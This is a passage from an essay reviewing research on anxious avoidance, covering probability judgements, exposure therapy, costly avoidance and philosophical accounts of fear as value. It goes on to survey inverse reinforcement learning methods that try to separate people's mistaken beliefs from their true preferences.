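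However, the wording of the question made that answer easy to give. It described the spider as non-venomous, and participants had read that the snake was a harmless boa constrictor from demonstrations at a zoo. Even among people with no particular fear of needles, 64% said the feeling would be worse than the danger. People might answer differently about flying, since a plane crash can't be described as harmless. Elsey and Kindt cite research in which the balance between danger and distress varied between phobias. In one study of people with animal phobias, a quarter were concerned about harm and half about emotions, especially disgust.

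Some fears combine the two, because the distress itself would cause the objective harm. A person on a ladder may expect to tremble so badly that they fall, and a person having an injection may expect to jerk their arm onto the needle. A fearful person may therefore be right to rate these harms as more likely than other people do. In the thesis, students who were afraid of heights put their own chance of freezing on the ladder and needing rescue at 30%, and predicted that 48% of phobic patients would freeze.

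### Belief and alief

In the philosopher Tamar Gendler's terms, someone who balks at stepping onto a glass bridge they know to be secure believes that the bridge is safe but "alieves" that it is dangerous. An alief is an automatic, emotional response to how a situation seems, and it can persist even when the person's considered belief contradicts it. Elsey suggests that fearful people may express the alief when they give a rating, while the prospect of money prompts them to retrieve the belief.

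An observer trying to infer someone's values has to decide which probability to use. Suppose a woman turns down €10 to stand near a spider, and the observer assumes she does so only because it might jump on her. If the observer uses 40% as her estimate of the chance of a jump, a jump must be at least as bad for her as losing €25. With 6%, it must be at least as bad as losing €167. If she refuses because she expects to feel terrible, both figures are wrong, however well the observer measured her belief.

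The bet is the better candidate for what people believe, because it is the answer they stand by when a mistake would cost them money. The alief may still explain some of the avoidance. A modeller could represent it as a Pavlovian push away from the spider, as part of the distress of being near one, or as a second probability that replaces the belief when the person acts. Elsey's experiments can't show which is right because they recorded hardly any avoidance. Only one woman dropped out because she did not want to do the task. The other fearful women in the group that went to the spider stepped into the enclosure barefoot, however likely they had said it was that the spider would run onto their feet.

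A simpler possibility is that the rating expresses a feeling rather than a probability. Hengen and Alpers (2019) discuss the "risk as feelings" hypothesis, which holds that the emotions people feel while considering an option shape their judgement of its risk. Elsey and Kindt suggest that some participants may choose a number to convey how much a thought affects them. A rating of 40 might then mean "possible, and horrible", which mixes a belief with a value. The correlation between ratings and emotion fits this account, but it would also appear if people were scared because they expected the spider to jump.

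Of the 60 people with a strong fear of needles, 32 thought they had probably given lower figures for patients than for themselves, and 29 of those said it was because they knew such events were unlikely. Another 26 had lowered at least one figure without acknowledging it. But some fearful people do believe their high estimates. Elsey's example is someone who sincerely believes that European waters are full of sharks. That person would presumably bet on it, and would need to learn the facts.

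These results also may not extend to other anxiety disorders. The participants had specific fears, mostly without a diagnosis, and a bet about a spider can be settled within minutes. A person with generalised anxiety may worry about losing their job in five years' time, which is much harder to bet on. A person with panic disorder may fear that a racing heart means a heart attack. Almost all of Elsey's students thought a heart attack very unlikely, even when they were imagining what they feared most, so we can learn little from their answers about people who mainly fear one.

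### The price of avoiding a spider

Researchers can also measure fear without ratings, by what people give up to escape it. In *The cost of fear* (Pittig, Brand and colleagues, 2014), the better-paying choices in a card game came with pictures of spiders. The 51 spider-fearful players tended to avoid those choices and so earned less than the 49 players who were not afraid. Pittig (2018) reports similar findings in patients with social anxiety disorder. Players in these games have to learn which cards pay best, so fearful players might also do worse because spiders distract them from learning.

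Boschet-Lange, Scherbaum and Pittig (2024), in *Temporal dynamics of costly avoidance in naturalistic fears*, removed the need to learn the odds by stating them. On each of 360 trials, 39 people with an intense fear of spiders and 40 without one chose between two options. One paid 25 cents and never led to a picture of a spider. The other paid 28 to 125 cents, and its chance of leading to one ranged from 0% to 100%. The fearful group chose the safe option more often and earned less. The chance of a spider also affected their mouse movements more than the money did.

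A picture can't bite, so an exaggerated belief about bites is no reason to pay to avoid the picture. The fearful participants were probably paying to avoid the experience of seeing it, although a reflex to withdraw could also explain the payments.

The design can also show whether people distort the stated odds, because it includes choices where the picture is certain and there are no odds to distort. Suppose someone would rather take the safe 25 cents than get 83 cents and be sure to see the picture, but would see it for 125 cents. Avoiding the picture is then worth between 58 and 100 cents to them. Avoiding a 10% chance of seeing it should be worth between 6 and 10 cents, so they should accept that chance for 36 cents, which is 11 more than the safe option pays. If they refuse, they are giving the 10% chance too much weight, as we would expect from Aue and Hoeppli's results.

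*Better safe than wealthy* used the balloon task for a similar purpose, with 35 people with and without a fear of spiders. A burst balloon also revealed a picture of either a spider or a butterfly. The fearful participants generally stopped earlier than the others, and much earlier when the picture would be a spider. Distrust of their own later choices, or a general aversion to losing money, should affect both kinds of balloon. Their extra caution with spider balloons therefore more likely reflects dislike of the picture, unless fear also made those balloons seem more likely to burst.

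In *The Price of Fear*, Garcia-Guerrero, O'Hora and Zgonnikov propose a way to measure directly how much reward each person will give up to avoid a feared image. A player chooses between two decks, and the one with higher rewards also shows the image. A program adjusts the rewards until it finds the difference at which the player will put up with the image. The researchers have reported only preliminary results.

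Such a price is harder to interpret with a live spider, because it could reflect the expected harm of a bite as well as distress and disgust. An experimenter could separate these by comparing what someone would pay to avoid a spider sealed behind glass with what they would pay to avoid the same spider loose on the table. If the two prices were nearly equal, beliefs that the spider would bite or jump could explain little of the avoidance.

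Pittig and colleagues describe the fearful players' choices as irrational because they cost money. But whether the choices were irrational depends on how much the players disliked what they were avoiding, as it did for the people who fled early from the virtual predator. Boschet-Lange and colleagues' fearful participants found the pictures highly unpleasant.

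## Whether avoidance survives a corrected belief

Avoidance that rests on a false belief should stop once the person gives up the belief. A woman may bet that a spider won't jump and still refuse to go near it. If she refuses because she half expects it to jump, convincing her that it won't should end the refusal.

If a person keeps avoiding something after the belief is corrected, the avoidance must have another cause, but that cause need not be a value. The person may expect to be terrified, have a Pavlovian bias, or be acting out of habit. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* points out that habit has no goal, so it persists whatever rewards the person misses. Treatment for anxiety comes closest to testing whether avoidance survives a corrected belief, because much of it consists of changing what people expect.

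### Exposure as a test of predictions

In exposure therapy, people repeatedly face what they fear in a safe setting. They may encounter the real thing, imagine it vividly or see it in virtual reality. Someone who fears a bodily sensation may bring it on deliberately. According to *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, the therapist and client prepare by ranking the feared situations. For a socially anxious client, meeting two or three friends might be near the bottom of the list and giving a public talk at the top.

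Many therapists now treat each exercise as a test of a prediction. The patient says what they expect to go wrong, does the exercise, and compares the prediction with what happened. The gap between them is called an *expectancy violation*. "I will have a heart attack on the bus" is a useful prediction because an uneventful ride contradicts it. "I will panic" is less useful because the patient may well panic.

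Pittig, Heinig and colleagues (2023), in *Change of Threat Expectancy as Mechanism of Exposure-Based Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders*, analysed records of 8,484 such exercises from 651 patients with panic disorder, agoraphobia, social anxiety disorder or several specific phobias. One suggested exercise was to take a crowded bus in hot weather without a phone. Beforehand, patients rated how likely the feared event was to happen. Afterwards, they rated how far it had happened and how likely it would be if they repeated the exercise. The researchers used these ratings to estimate each patient's learning rate, meaning the fraction of the gap between the expected and actual outcome that carried over into the new expectation.

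Suppose a patient thinks there is an 80% chance that an audience will laugh, and nobody does. Their estimate for the next talk falls to 28% if they have the average learning rate of 0.65, but only to 60% if their rate is 0.25. A quarter of the patients had rates below 0.5.

The researchers had symptom scores from the end of treatment for 605 of the patients. The size of a patient's expectancy violations did not predict recovery, but patients who changed their expectations more recovered better, and learning rate was the strongest predictor. Apparently the patient has to conclude that the feared event is unlikely, not just see that it fails to happen. This supports the view that false beliefs maintain anxiety, though a patient who feels better for some other reason may also start to rate dangers as less likely.

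A corrected belief may not stay corrected. *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* describes a theory on which a patient who links buses with heart attacks keeps that link and learns a second one, between buses and safety, that competes with it. A patient who starts avoiding buses again a year later may have returned to the old belief, so the relapse doesn't prove that the belief never caused the avoidance.

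### Probability, cost and the order of change

Pittig, Heinig and colleagues asked patients how likely the feared event was but not how bad it would be. Several studies of social anxiety included both questions.

Foa, Franklin and colleagues (1996), in *Cognitive Biases in Generalized Social Phobia*, gave people with a fear of many social situations cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on both thoughts and behaviour. After 14 weeks, the patients rated bad social events as less likely and their consequences as less severe. Only the drop in expected severity statistically accounted for their improvement. Hofmann (2004), in *Cognitive Mediation of Treatment Change in Social Phobia*, randomly assigned 90 people to CBT, to exposure without explicit work on thoughts, or to a waiting list. A drop in expected severity again statistically accounted for improvement in both treatments.

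On these results, people seem to recover because they mind embarrassment less, which would be a change in value. But Hofmann did not measure how likely people thought embarrassment was. McManus and colleagues measured both in 2000, and changes in how bad people thought embarrassment would be explained none of the improvement after accounting for changes in how likely they thought it was. All these researchers also took measurements only before and after treatment, so they couldn't tell whether the ratings fell before the fear did or as a result of the fear falling.

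Smits, Rosenfield and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Social Anxiety Reduction*, tested whether beliefs or fear changed first. Within one week, 53 adults with social phobia each gave as many as 15 three-minute speeches to an audience of four. Before each speech, they rated how likely and how bad ten outcomes would be, such as their mind going blank or people ridiculing them, and how afraid they expected to be. Afterward, they rated the worst fear they had felt.

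Fear fell by about 7.5 points out of 100 per speech in the first session, and more slowly in later ones. Lower estimates of how likely a feared outcome was accounted for 27% to 30% of the reduction, and lower estimates of how bad it would be accounted for 7% to 13%. When a person's probability estimate dropped, their fear during the next speech tended to drop too, but a drop in their severity estimate had no such effect. After a less frightening speech, people lowered both estimates. Lower probability estimates thus seemed to be both a cause and a result of reduced fear, while lower severity estimates seemed to be only a result.

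This is better evidence about order than the earlier studies could provide, and it favours belief over value. However, the ten outcomes included sweating, blushing and trembling, which are signs of fear. Someone who expects to tremble is partly predicting their own distress, so part of the "probability" measured here reflects foreseen distress rather than exaggerated danger. Smits and colleagues got similar results when they added expected fear to the analysis, which partly answers this concern. The treatment was also short and covered only public speaking. The order was different in weekly ratings from 163 people in treatment for social anxiety disorder. Early in treatment, the estimated severity of outcomes predicted later anxiety, and towards the end their estimated probability did.

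Cost ratings, too, reflect beliefs as well as values. Possis, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of cognitive and behavioral approaches for reducing cost bias*, describe people with social phobia as overestimating the cost of events that are objectively not catastrophic. A person can overestimate a cost only if part of it is a matter of fact. Suppose a man rates stumbling over his words at 60. Embarrassment accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 50 come from his belief that he has a 50% chance of losing his colleagues' respect, a loss he rates at 100. If he learns that the chance is 2%, his rating falls to 12, although he values respect and minds embarrassment as much as before. To find out whether his values had changed, a researcher would have to ask him how bad the stumble would be if it had no further consequences.

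Expected fear may matter as much as either estimate. In the speech study, it accounted for 16% of the fall in fear within the first session and 59% within the third. Among the 268 panic patients in *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, those whose expected fear fell more during treatment had recovered better on every measure at follow-up. Yet the gap between the fear they predicted and the fear they felt stayed about the same. Their predictions fell mainly because they felt less fear, not because they had corrected a mistaken prediction. Someone who had stayed at home because they correctly expected to be very afraid would improve in the same way.

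### What facts achieve without practice

Exposure gives people facts and practice at the same time, so comparing it with education alone should help separate their effects. *Single-Session Therapy by Appointment for the Treatment of Anxiety Disorders* lists a trial by Ollendick and colleagues with 196 young people aged 7 to 16, whose phobias included dogs, thunderstorms and the dark. Eighty-five had three hours of exposure, 70 had three hours of education and support, and 41 waited. Both treatments worked better than waiting, and clinicians rated the results of exposure higher than those of education.

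So facts and support help, but facing the dog helps more. Belief may still have kept the remaining children away from dogs, because a child who hears that most dogs are friendly may not believe it until they have stroked one.

Exposure seems to help more when people also work on their beliefs. In *Cognitive restructuring before exposure therapy or behavioral experiments* (2025), 249 adults who were anxious about public speaking had one intensive session of exposure. Some examined their threat beliefs before they spoke, and others used the speeches to test those beliefs. Both groups improved more than people who spoke without discussing what they expected. People whose expectations changed more during the exercises also became less anxious.

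Fear of flying seems to depend less on beliefs about the outside world. In *A controlled study of virtual reality exposure therapy*, people had four sessions of anxiety management training, then exposure to either a virtual aeroplane or a real one at an airport. By six months after treatment, 93% of each group had flown. A virtual aeroplane can't crash, so sitting in one provides no evidence about how often real ones do. If these people had avoided flying mainly because they thought crashes were common, the virtual flights should have helped little. The training may have corrected some beliefs, but a more natural explanation is that the cabin became less frightening or that people discovered they could cope with it.

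### Paying people to approach

Another way to reduce avoidance is to offer a larger reward for the avoided option. Pittig and Dehler (2019), in *Same fear responses, less avoidance*, had 223 volunteers choose repeatedly between two options. One led to a coloured shape that came with an electric shock 70% of the time, and the other led to a different shape that never came with a shock. For some volunteers, the shock option also offered a 60% chance of 50 cents in pretend money, while the safe option offered a 40% chance of 20 cents, so the shock option paid 22 cents more on average.

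Volunteers without rewards increasingly chose the safe option, while those with rewards chose the safe and risky options about equally often. Yet the groups did not differ in how likely they thought a shock was, or in how much they sweated, a bodily sign of fear, when they saw the shape that came before it. They differed only in what they gave up by choosing the safe option. An observer who treated avoidance as a measure of fear would have wrongly concluded that the rewarded volunteers were less afraid.

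The researchers then stopped the shocks without telling the volunteers. Volunteers who had never received rewards kept avoiding the option linked to shocks, so they were slower to discover that the shocks had stopped. Those who had earned rewards kept choosing both options, even when the rewards had also stopped.

People with a real phobic fear did not keep approaching what they feared after the rewards for doing so ended. In *Social and monetary incentives counteract fear-driven avoidance*, Pittig, Hengen and colleagues (2018) had people choose between two decks of cards, one that always led to a picture of a spider and one that always led to a butterfly. When both decks paid the same hypothetical 50 cents, spider-fearful people avoided the spider deck. When the spider deck paid €2 and the butterfly deck paid nothing, they chose the spider deck about as often as people without the fear.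 In a second experiment, the €2 rewards came first, and the fearful participants went back to avoiding the spider deck within 20 choices after the rewards ended.

The difference may arise because only the volunteers in the shock experiment had a false belief to correct. They expected shocks that no longer came, and they learned this by approaching. The spider deck led to a spider every time, as the players expected, so once the extra money was gone they had no reason to put up with the picture. The experiments also differed in other ways, including how long people spent approaching, so this explanation needs a direct test.

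Avoidance can also stop before fear declines. Pittig and Wong (2021), in *Incentive-based, instructed, and social observational extinction of avoidance*, taught 160 people to prevent shocks by pressing a button, then switched the shocks off. Some participants could earn ten cents each time they chose not to prevent the shock. Others were instructed to do so and test what they expected. Both groups largely stopped avoiding while they were still afraid, and their fear declined afterward. A therapist who saw the avoidance and the belief disappear in the same month might easily assume that the belief changed first.

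How much people give up to avoid something affects what we can infer when the avoidance persists. In Vervliet and Indekeu's *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (2015), people learned to click a button to cancel a shock signalled by a blue lamp. The researchers then took the button away and showed the lamp without shocks until the fear had faded. When they returned the button, people clicked it again. This is weak evidence of a lasting value, or even of a lasting fear, because people gave up nothing by clicking, so even someone who thought the chance of a shock was one in a thousand would have reason to click.

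Avoidance is harder to explain away when it persists even though it means giving something up. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, people gave up rewards to avoid a picture that they had learned to associate with shocks. They did so less as the task went on, but still often avoided the picture after 324 trials without a shock. Vervliet and Indekeu describe a similar result in rats, which returned to a platform that had once protected them from shocks, although they no longer froze in fear and could not reach their food from it.

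### Recovery and failure are both ambiguous

A patient's recovery doesn't show that a false belief caused the avoidance, because therapy can change more than beliefs. In the speech study, people's estimates of how likely a bad outcome was and how bad it would be fell over the same 15 speeches as their expected and actual fear. Familiarity can also make something bother a person less without teaching them any fact about it. Someone who comes to like olives by eating them was never mistaken about olives. In the card experiments, people rated the spider picture as less frightening after seeing it repeatedly, though it had never threatened them.

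Therapists also give approval, which is itself an incentive. In one version of the card game, the rewards were photographs of happy faces with compliments underneath, and these led fearful players to choose the spider deck about half the time. A patient might likewise board a plane partly to please the therapist.

Failure of exposure therapy is no easier to interpret. *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* reports that up to half of people make no clinically significant gains. Some of them may have accurate beliefs and an unusual value. Others may be like the patients with low learning rates, who kept expecting the feared event even after seeing that it didn't happen. Only people who now rate the danger correctly, and would bet accordingly, can show whether avoidance survives a corrected belief.

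### A fear that the person doesn't believe

A woman could pass that check and still avoid flying. She now knows that flying is safe and would bet on it, but she pays €120 extra to take the train whenever she visits her sister, because the flight would mean hours of terror. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire like hers rational, or truly her own.

Richard Brandt's test, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is the closest to therapy. Brandt counts a desire or aversion as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind when they matter. He argues that irrational aversions can come from generalising from untypical cases, as a child bitten by one dog might fear all dogs.

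The woman on the train knows the accident figures, but she may never have pictured thousands of dull, safe landings when her stomach tightens at the booking page. Her aversion to flying is irrational by Brandt's standard if picturing them repeatedly at such moments would end her fear, and rational otherwise. Recovery after exposure therapy wouldn't prove the aversion irrational, because Brandt required the facts alone to cause the change, without rewards, a therapist's prestige or artificial relaxation.

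On this view, an aversion too ingrained for facts to change counts as rational, an awkward consequence that Brandt accepted. A mild fear of flying could then be irrational and a severe one rational, just because the severe one is harder to change. Vividness can also distort what people want, so a passenger who kept picturing the true details of one crash might lose a sensible willingness to fly.

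Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) asks instead what people want their own desires to be. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to determine what he does, while a willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. Travellers who avoid planes can differ in the same way. One resents every long train journey and wishes she weren't choosing out of fear. Another loves trains and regards the fear as part of who she is. On Frankfurt's view, the avoidance is the train-lover's own in a way that it isn't the resentful traveller's.

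But endorsement can itself rest on a false belief. The train-lover may have accepted her fear only because she thinks such fears never go away, and she might change her mind if she heard how many people flew after treatment. The contrast with addiction also oversimplifies the resentful traveller's attitude, since she can wish she had no terror and still fully endorse staying off planes for as long as she has it. People with migraines likewise wish they didn't have them but endorse taking painkillers when they do.

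In *The Significance of Recalcitrant Emotion* (2003), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson discuss emotions that persist against a person's own judgement, such as fear of flying in someone who thinks it is safe. If fear were simply a belief that something is dangerous, that person would believe both that flying is dangerous and that it isn't. D'Arms and Jacobson reject that account of fear and hold that an emotion can conflict with a judgement without being a contradictory judgement, much as Gendler's aliefs can.

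They also separate whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to feel. Fear fits what is dangerous, so by her own judgment the woman's fear of the plane doesn't fit, but it is still awful to feel. Anyone inferring her values should therefore count the hours of terror as a real drawback of the flight, rather than read the fear as a high estimate of the chance of a crash or an unusual horror of crashing.

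The best argument for treating the woman's avoidance of flying as a genuine value is that similar avoidance seems reasonable when the suffering has another cause. Someone who gets badly seasick may know that the ferry is safe and that the nausea serves no purpose, yet nobody thinks they are mistaken to pay extra for the tunnel. The woman on the train has also predicted her own suffering correctly, and her choice to avoid it doesn't depend on any false belief about planes.

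The argument for treating her terror of flying as a symptom starts from whether she would willingly give it up. She would probably take a pill that removed the terror and changed nothing else, and then book a flight. Someone who avoids flying because of carbon emissions would refuse a pill that stopped them caring about the climate, because they would regard losing that concern as a loss. It is better to ask people whether they want such a change before treatment than after, since a person whose values had changed might approve of the change simply because they now had the new ones.

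The two arguments are compatible because one concerns the woman's dislike of terror and the other the terror that planes cause her. The pill would remove that terror, which she would rather lose, but she would dislike being terrified as much as ever. This dislike is a genuine value that almost everyone shares. An observer who records only that she prefers the train by €120 will predict her choices correctly until she is cured and wrongly afterwards. Recording instead that she hates terror and that planes currently terrify her would let the observer predict her choices both before and after the cure.

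Unlike the pill, a real treatment such as exposure therapy requires her to feel some of the terror first. If she turns it down, she may be content with trains, or she may be avoiding the therapy for the same reason she avoids the plane.

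## Algorithms that estimate beliefs and rewards together

An observer who separately records that a traveller hates terror and that planes terrify her can predict what she will do after treatment. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) programs can't make that kind of distinction because they assume that a person knows how the world works, so any regular pattern in the person's behaviour must come from rewards. Over the past decade, computer scientists have tried to fix this by estimating beliefs as well as rewards.

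### What the wrong assumption costs

The outing example has already shown the problem. If a program assumes that the person who puts the risk of harm at 0.2 knows the true figure, 0.001, it must put the cost of the harm above 15,000, though it is really 100. If the person goes out about one day in 150, which implies that going is worth 5 units less than staying, then 15 − 0.001C = −5 and the inferred cost C is 20,000. In general,

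inferred cost = true cost × (believed probability / assumed probability),

so a person who exaggerates a risk 200-fold appears to dread the harm 200 times as much as they do.

An assistant that acts on this figure will give up too much for safety. Suppose one route carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of the harm, and another halves the risk but takes an extra hour, which the person values at 5 units. The assistant values the reduction in risk at 0.0005 × 20,000 = 10 units and picks the longer route, although by the person's own values the reduction is worth only 0.05 units. The assistant would also recommend a medical treatment with guaranteed side effects as bad as losing 500 units to remove a 5% chance of the harm, because it values removing that chance at 1,000 units instead of 5.

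The assistant would also see no benefit in telling the person the true risk, because it assumes they already know it. Yet telling them is the most useful thing it could do, worth 14.9 units for every outing they would otherwise miss.

Developers already use IRL on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. In such data, a driver who avoids a bridge because they wrongly think it might collapse looks the same as a driver who dislikes the bridge.

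### Estimating both at once

The obvious remedy is to allow for false beliefs in the program's model of a person. Evans and colleagues describe a person by their utilities, their beliefs about the state of the world, how impatient they are, whether they foresee their own impatience, and how randomly they choose. The program is given the map and the effect of each move. It simulates many possible people and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those who would probably have acted as the real person did.

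In one example, someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. They may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the shorter route, or they may have wanted noodles and thought the noodle shop was open. The program keeps both explanations and calculates how they depend on other facts. For example, the person probably likes noodles if they were confident that the noodle shop was open, but the walk is no evidence about whether they like noodles if they knew it was closed.

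This approach would not settle the case of the outing. Suppose the program allows two possible beliefs about the risk, 0.001 and 0.2, and two possible values for how bad the person would find the feared outcome, 100 and 20,000. Someone with both low numbers would go out almost every day, and someone with both high numbers would never go, so a year with two or three outings rules out both. The two remaining people, one with a false belief and one with an extreme value, behave identically. If the program starts with odds of ten to one in favor of a false belief, the odds will still be ten to one after a decade of observation.

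Evans and colleagues compared their program's inferences with the judgements of people who watched a fictional character and explained its choices. They did not infer any real person's preferences. When the character chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, the program gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. Agreement with onlookers is a weak standard for judging inferences about anxious avoidance, because onlookers may misread it too. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

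Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, stated the full problem of estimating a person's rewards, their beliefs about what actions do, and what the actions really do, all from one record of behaviour. In their experiments, however, they assumed that the beliefs were correct. A simulated traveller crossed a map on which moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. The method needed fewer demonstrations than competing methods, partly because it used the traveller's choices as evidence about the terrain. If a knowledgeable guide always walks round a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross. But if an anxious person avoids it because of an exaggerated fear, the same reasoning would make the forest seem harder to cross than it is.

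A later method allows for some error in the beliefs. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the rewards and beliefs that maximise the average of

log π(a | s) + λ log P(s′ | s, a).

The first term is high if the estimates predict the person's actions. The second is high if the estimated beliefs predict what happened after those actions, and λ measures how accurate the analyst thinks the person is. Wei and colleagues say that without such a constraint, an analyst couldn't tell a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs, and that their constraint only partly solves this problem. With an anxious person, the analyst could similarly confuse a truly terrible harm with falsely pessimistic beliefs.

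The second term doesn't help with avoidance, because it covers only actions that the person took. If they never go out, it doesn't constrain the estimate of what they believe about going out. If they go out rarely, it can make the estimate worse. Suppose the record contains 20 safe outings. A belief that the risk is 0.2 gives that record a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, while the accurate belief of 0.001 gives it 98%. With λ at 1, the term favours the accurate belief by about 85 to 1, so the program returns the inflated cost of 20,000.

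Wei and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks. When λ is high, the method plans for the worst in situations the record doesn't cover, which made its behaviour more robust in these tests. An assistant built this way would assume the worst about the places an anxious person avoids, because the record doesn't cover them.

### Fixing one to find the other

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) estimates beliefs and rewards in separate stages. The person first does several tasks whose rewards the analyst knows. The program assumes that the person chooses nearly the best actions given their beliefs, and searches for the beliefs about the effects of actions that best explain what they do. It then holds those beliefs fixed while it infers the rewards in other tasks.

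The outing example shows why this helps. Suppose the harm is being hit by a car, and the person has to send a £100 vase by courier along the same streets. If they would pay up to £20 to insure it against a collision, they believe the risk is 20%. Their occasional outings then imply that 15 − 0.2C = −5, so C, the disutility of the harm, is 100, which is correct. If they would pay only 10 pence, they know the true risk is 0.1%, and C really is 20,000.

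In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of users with false beliefs, while the two-stage method learned them accurately. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated rewards and beliefs together beat random guessing but did much worse than the two-stage method.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the first stage on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft to one of nine landing sites. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and the program's best explanation of their actions was that they expected a slower game. When the program then replaced each command with the one that would produce the movement the player apparently expected, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the craft did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

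This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful, although nobody measured the players' beliefs independently. But the human experiment did not include the second stage, in which the program infers unknown rewards. The same kind of help also wouldn't work for anxiety, since an assistant can't make streets match a person's expectations. Reddy and colleagues mention a closer model for helping with anxiety, a program by Rafferty and colleagues that infers a student's misconceptions and uses them to choose hints.

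The method needs more than one training task, because with only one, the belief that every action will bring the best possible result could explain any behaviour. The analyst must also know what the actions really do, and the person's beliefs must stay the same over time and across tasks.

That last condition may well fail in anxious people. In Elsey's experiments, fearful students rated the dangers as far more likely for themselves than for other people, although the two questions also differed in other ways. Someone who thinks cars are a danger mainly to themselves would pay only 10 pence to insure the vase. The program would then infer that they know the true risk of going out, and would again estimate a cost of 20,000.

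Neuroscientists also study animals and people who act as well as they can on wrong beliefs about a task. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, say that inferring both rewards and beliefs about dynamics is ill-posed in general, but solvable if the model is constrained enough. In their method, inverse rational control, the analyst specifies the structure of the task but leaves a few numbers unknown, such as how far the person thinks each movement takes them. A neural network learns the best behaviour for every combination of those numbers. The analyst then looks for the combination whose best behaviour is closest to what the person did.

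Suppose someone walking in the dark wants to stop at a firefly ten metres away. They think each step covers a metre, but it covers only 80 centimetres, so they stop after ten steps, two metres short. A standard program would try to explain this by something desirable about that spot. Inverse rational control can instead infer that the person overestimates the length of their steps. Daptardar and colleagues tested it on simulated players of a firefly-catching game and recovered how far the players thought each action moved them and how uncertain they thought their movement was. The researchers did not try to recover rewards at the same time, so the test doesn't show that the method can separate belief from value.

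*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that estimates costs along with uncertainty. In one simulation, a traveller who can see where they are only near a light walks to the light before heading for their target. This detour could be a way to get their bearings or a sign that they like being in the light. The traveller had no liking for light, and the method correctly attributed the detour to poor vision. A standard method that did not represent uncertainty attributed it to a desire to be in that part of the room.

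This result is encouraging because it distinguishes behavior caused by what someone knows from behavior caused by what they want. But the simulated traveller was uncertain rather than mistaken, and knew how poor their vision was. The person at home is confident in a risk estimate that is 200 times too high.

| Method | What the analyst has to know | What the program estimates | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
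| Evans and colleagues | The map, the effects of moves and the possible biases | Utilities, beliefs, impatience and randomness | Simulated choices, which human onlookers also judged |
| Herman and colleagues | Which features the rewards depend on | Rewards and effects of actions, with beliefs assumed correct | Simulation |
| Reddy and colleagues | Rewards in the training tasks and the real effects of actions | Beliefs, then rewards in new tasks | Beliefs in 12 players; rewards in simulation |
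| Daptardar and colleagues | The structure of the task | Believed effects and uncertainty of movement | Simulation |
| Straub and colleagues | The form of the movements, noise and costs | Costs and noise | Simulation |

### What uncertain choices reveal

The choice of situations to observe matters as much as the choice of algorithm. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that decisions under uncertainty can reveal values that obvious decisions do not. If a perfectly reliable test shows that a traveller is free of a dangerous disease, nobody would quarantine them. People may disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller who has symptoms but no test result, and their answers show how they weigh freedom of movement against public health.

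The same applies to outings. If the chance of harm on a given day is q, going is worth 15 − 100q to a person with ordinary values, so they should stay at home whenever q is above 0.15. An analyst who sees them decide at many different levels of risk can find the point where they switch and calculate the cost of the harm as 15 / 0.15 = 100. Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions m needs to be at least

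m = ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε),

where ε is the largest acceptable error in the switching point, δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error, and p_c measures how densely the observed risks cluster around that point. With risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, finding the switching point to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 74 decisions. It takes 738 if risks near the switching point are only a tenth as common. If every outing is either certainly safe or certainly harmful, no number of decisions is enough.

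The proof assumes that the person and the algorithm both know the true odds. Someone who thinks every small risk is 200 times its real size will switch at a true risk of 0.00075, and the analyst will again calculate a cost of 20,000 (15 / 0.00075).

Laidlaw and Russell extend their result to some people who make mistakes, such as an emergency doctor who considers only a patient's blood pressure and heart rate. The extension doesn't cover someone who exaggerates every risk, because it applies only to people who use the cut-off that works best at the true odds, given the evidence they consider. The result is most useful for anxiety when a trusted device sets the odds, as in the gambling tasks.

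### How wrong the model of the person can be

No program will have a perfect model of a human being. Joar Skalse's thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which draws on papers written with Alessandro Abate, examines how errors in the model affect the inferred rewards. The problem may be manageable if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the rewards, but insurmountable in practice if they can cause large ones. The thesis derives exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred rewards become wrong.

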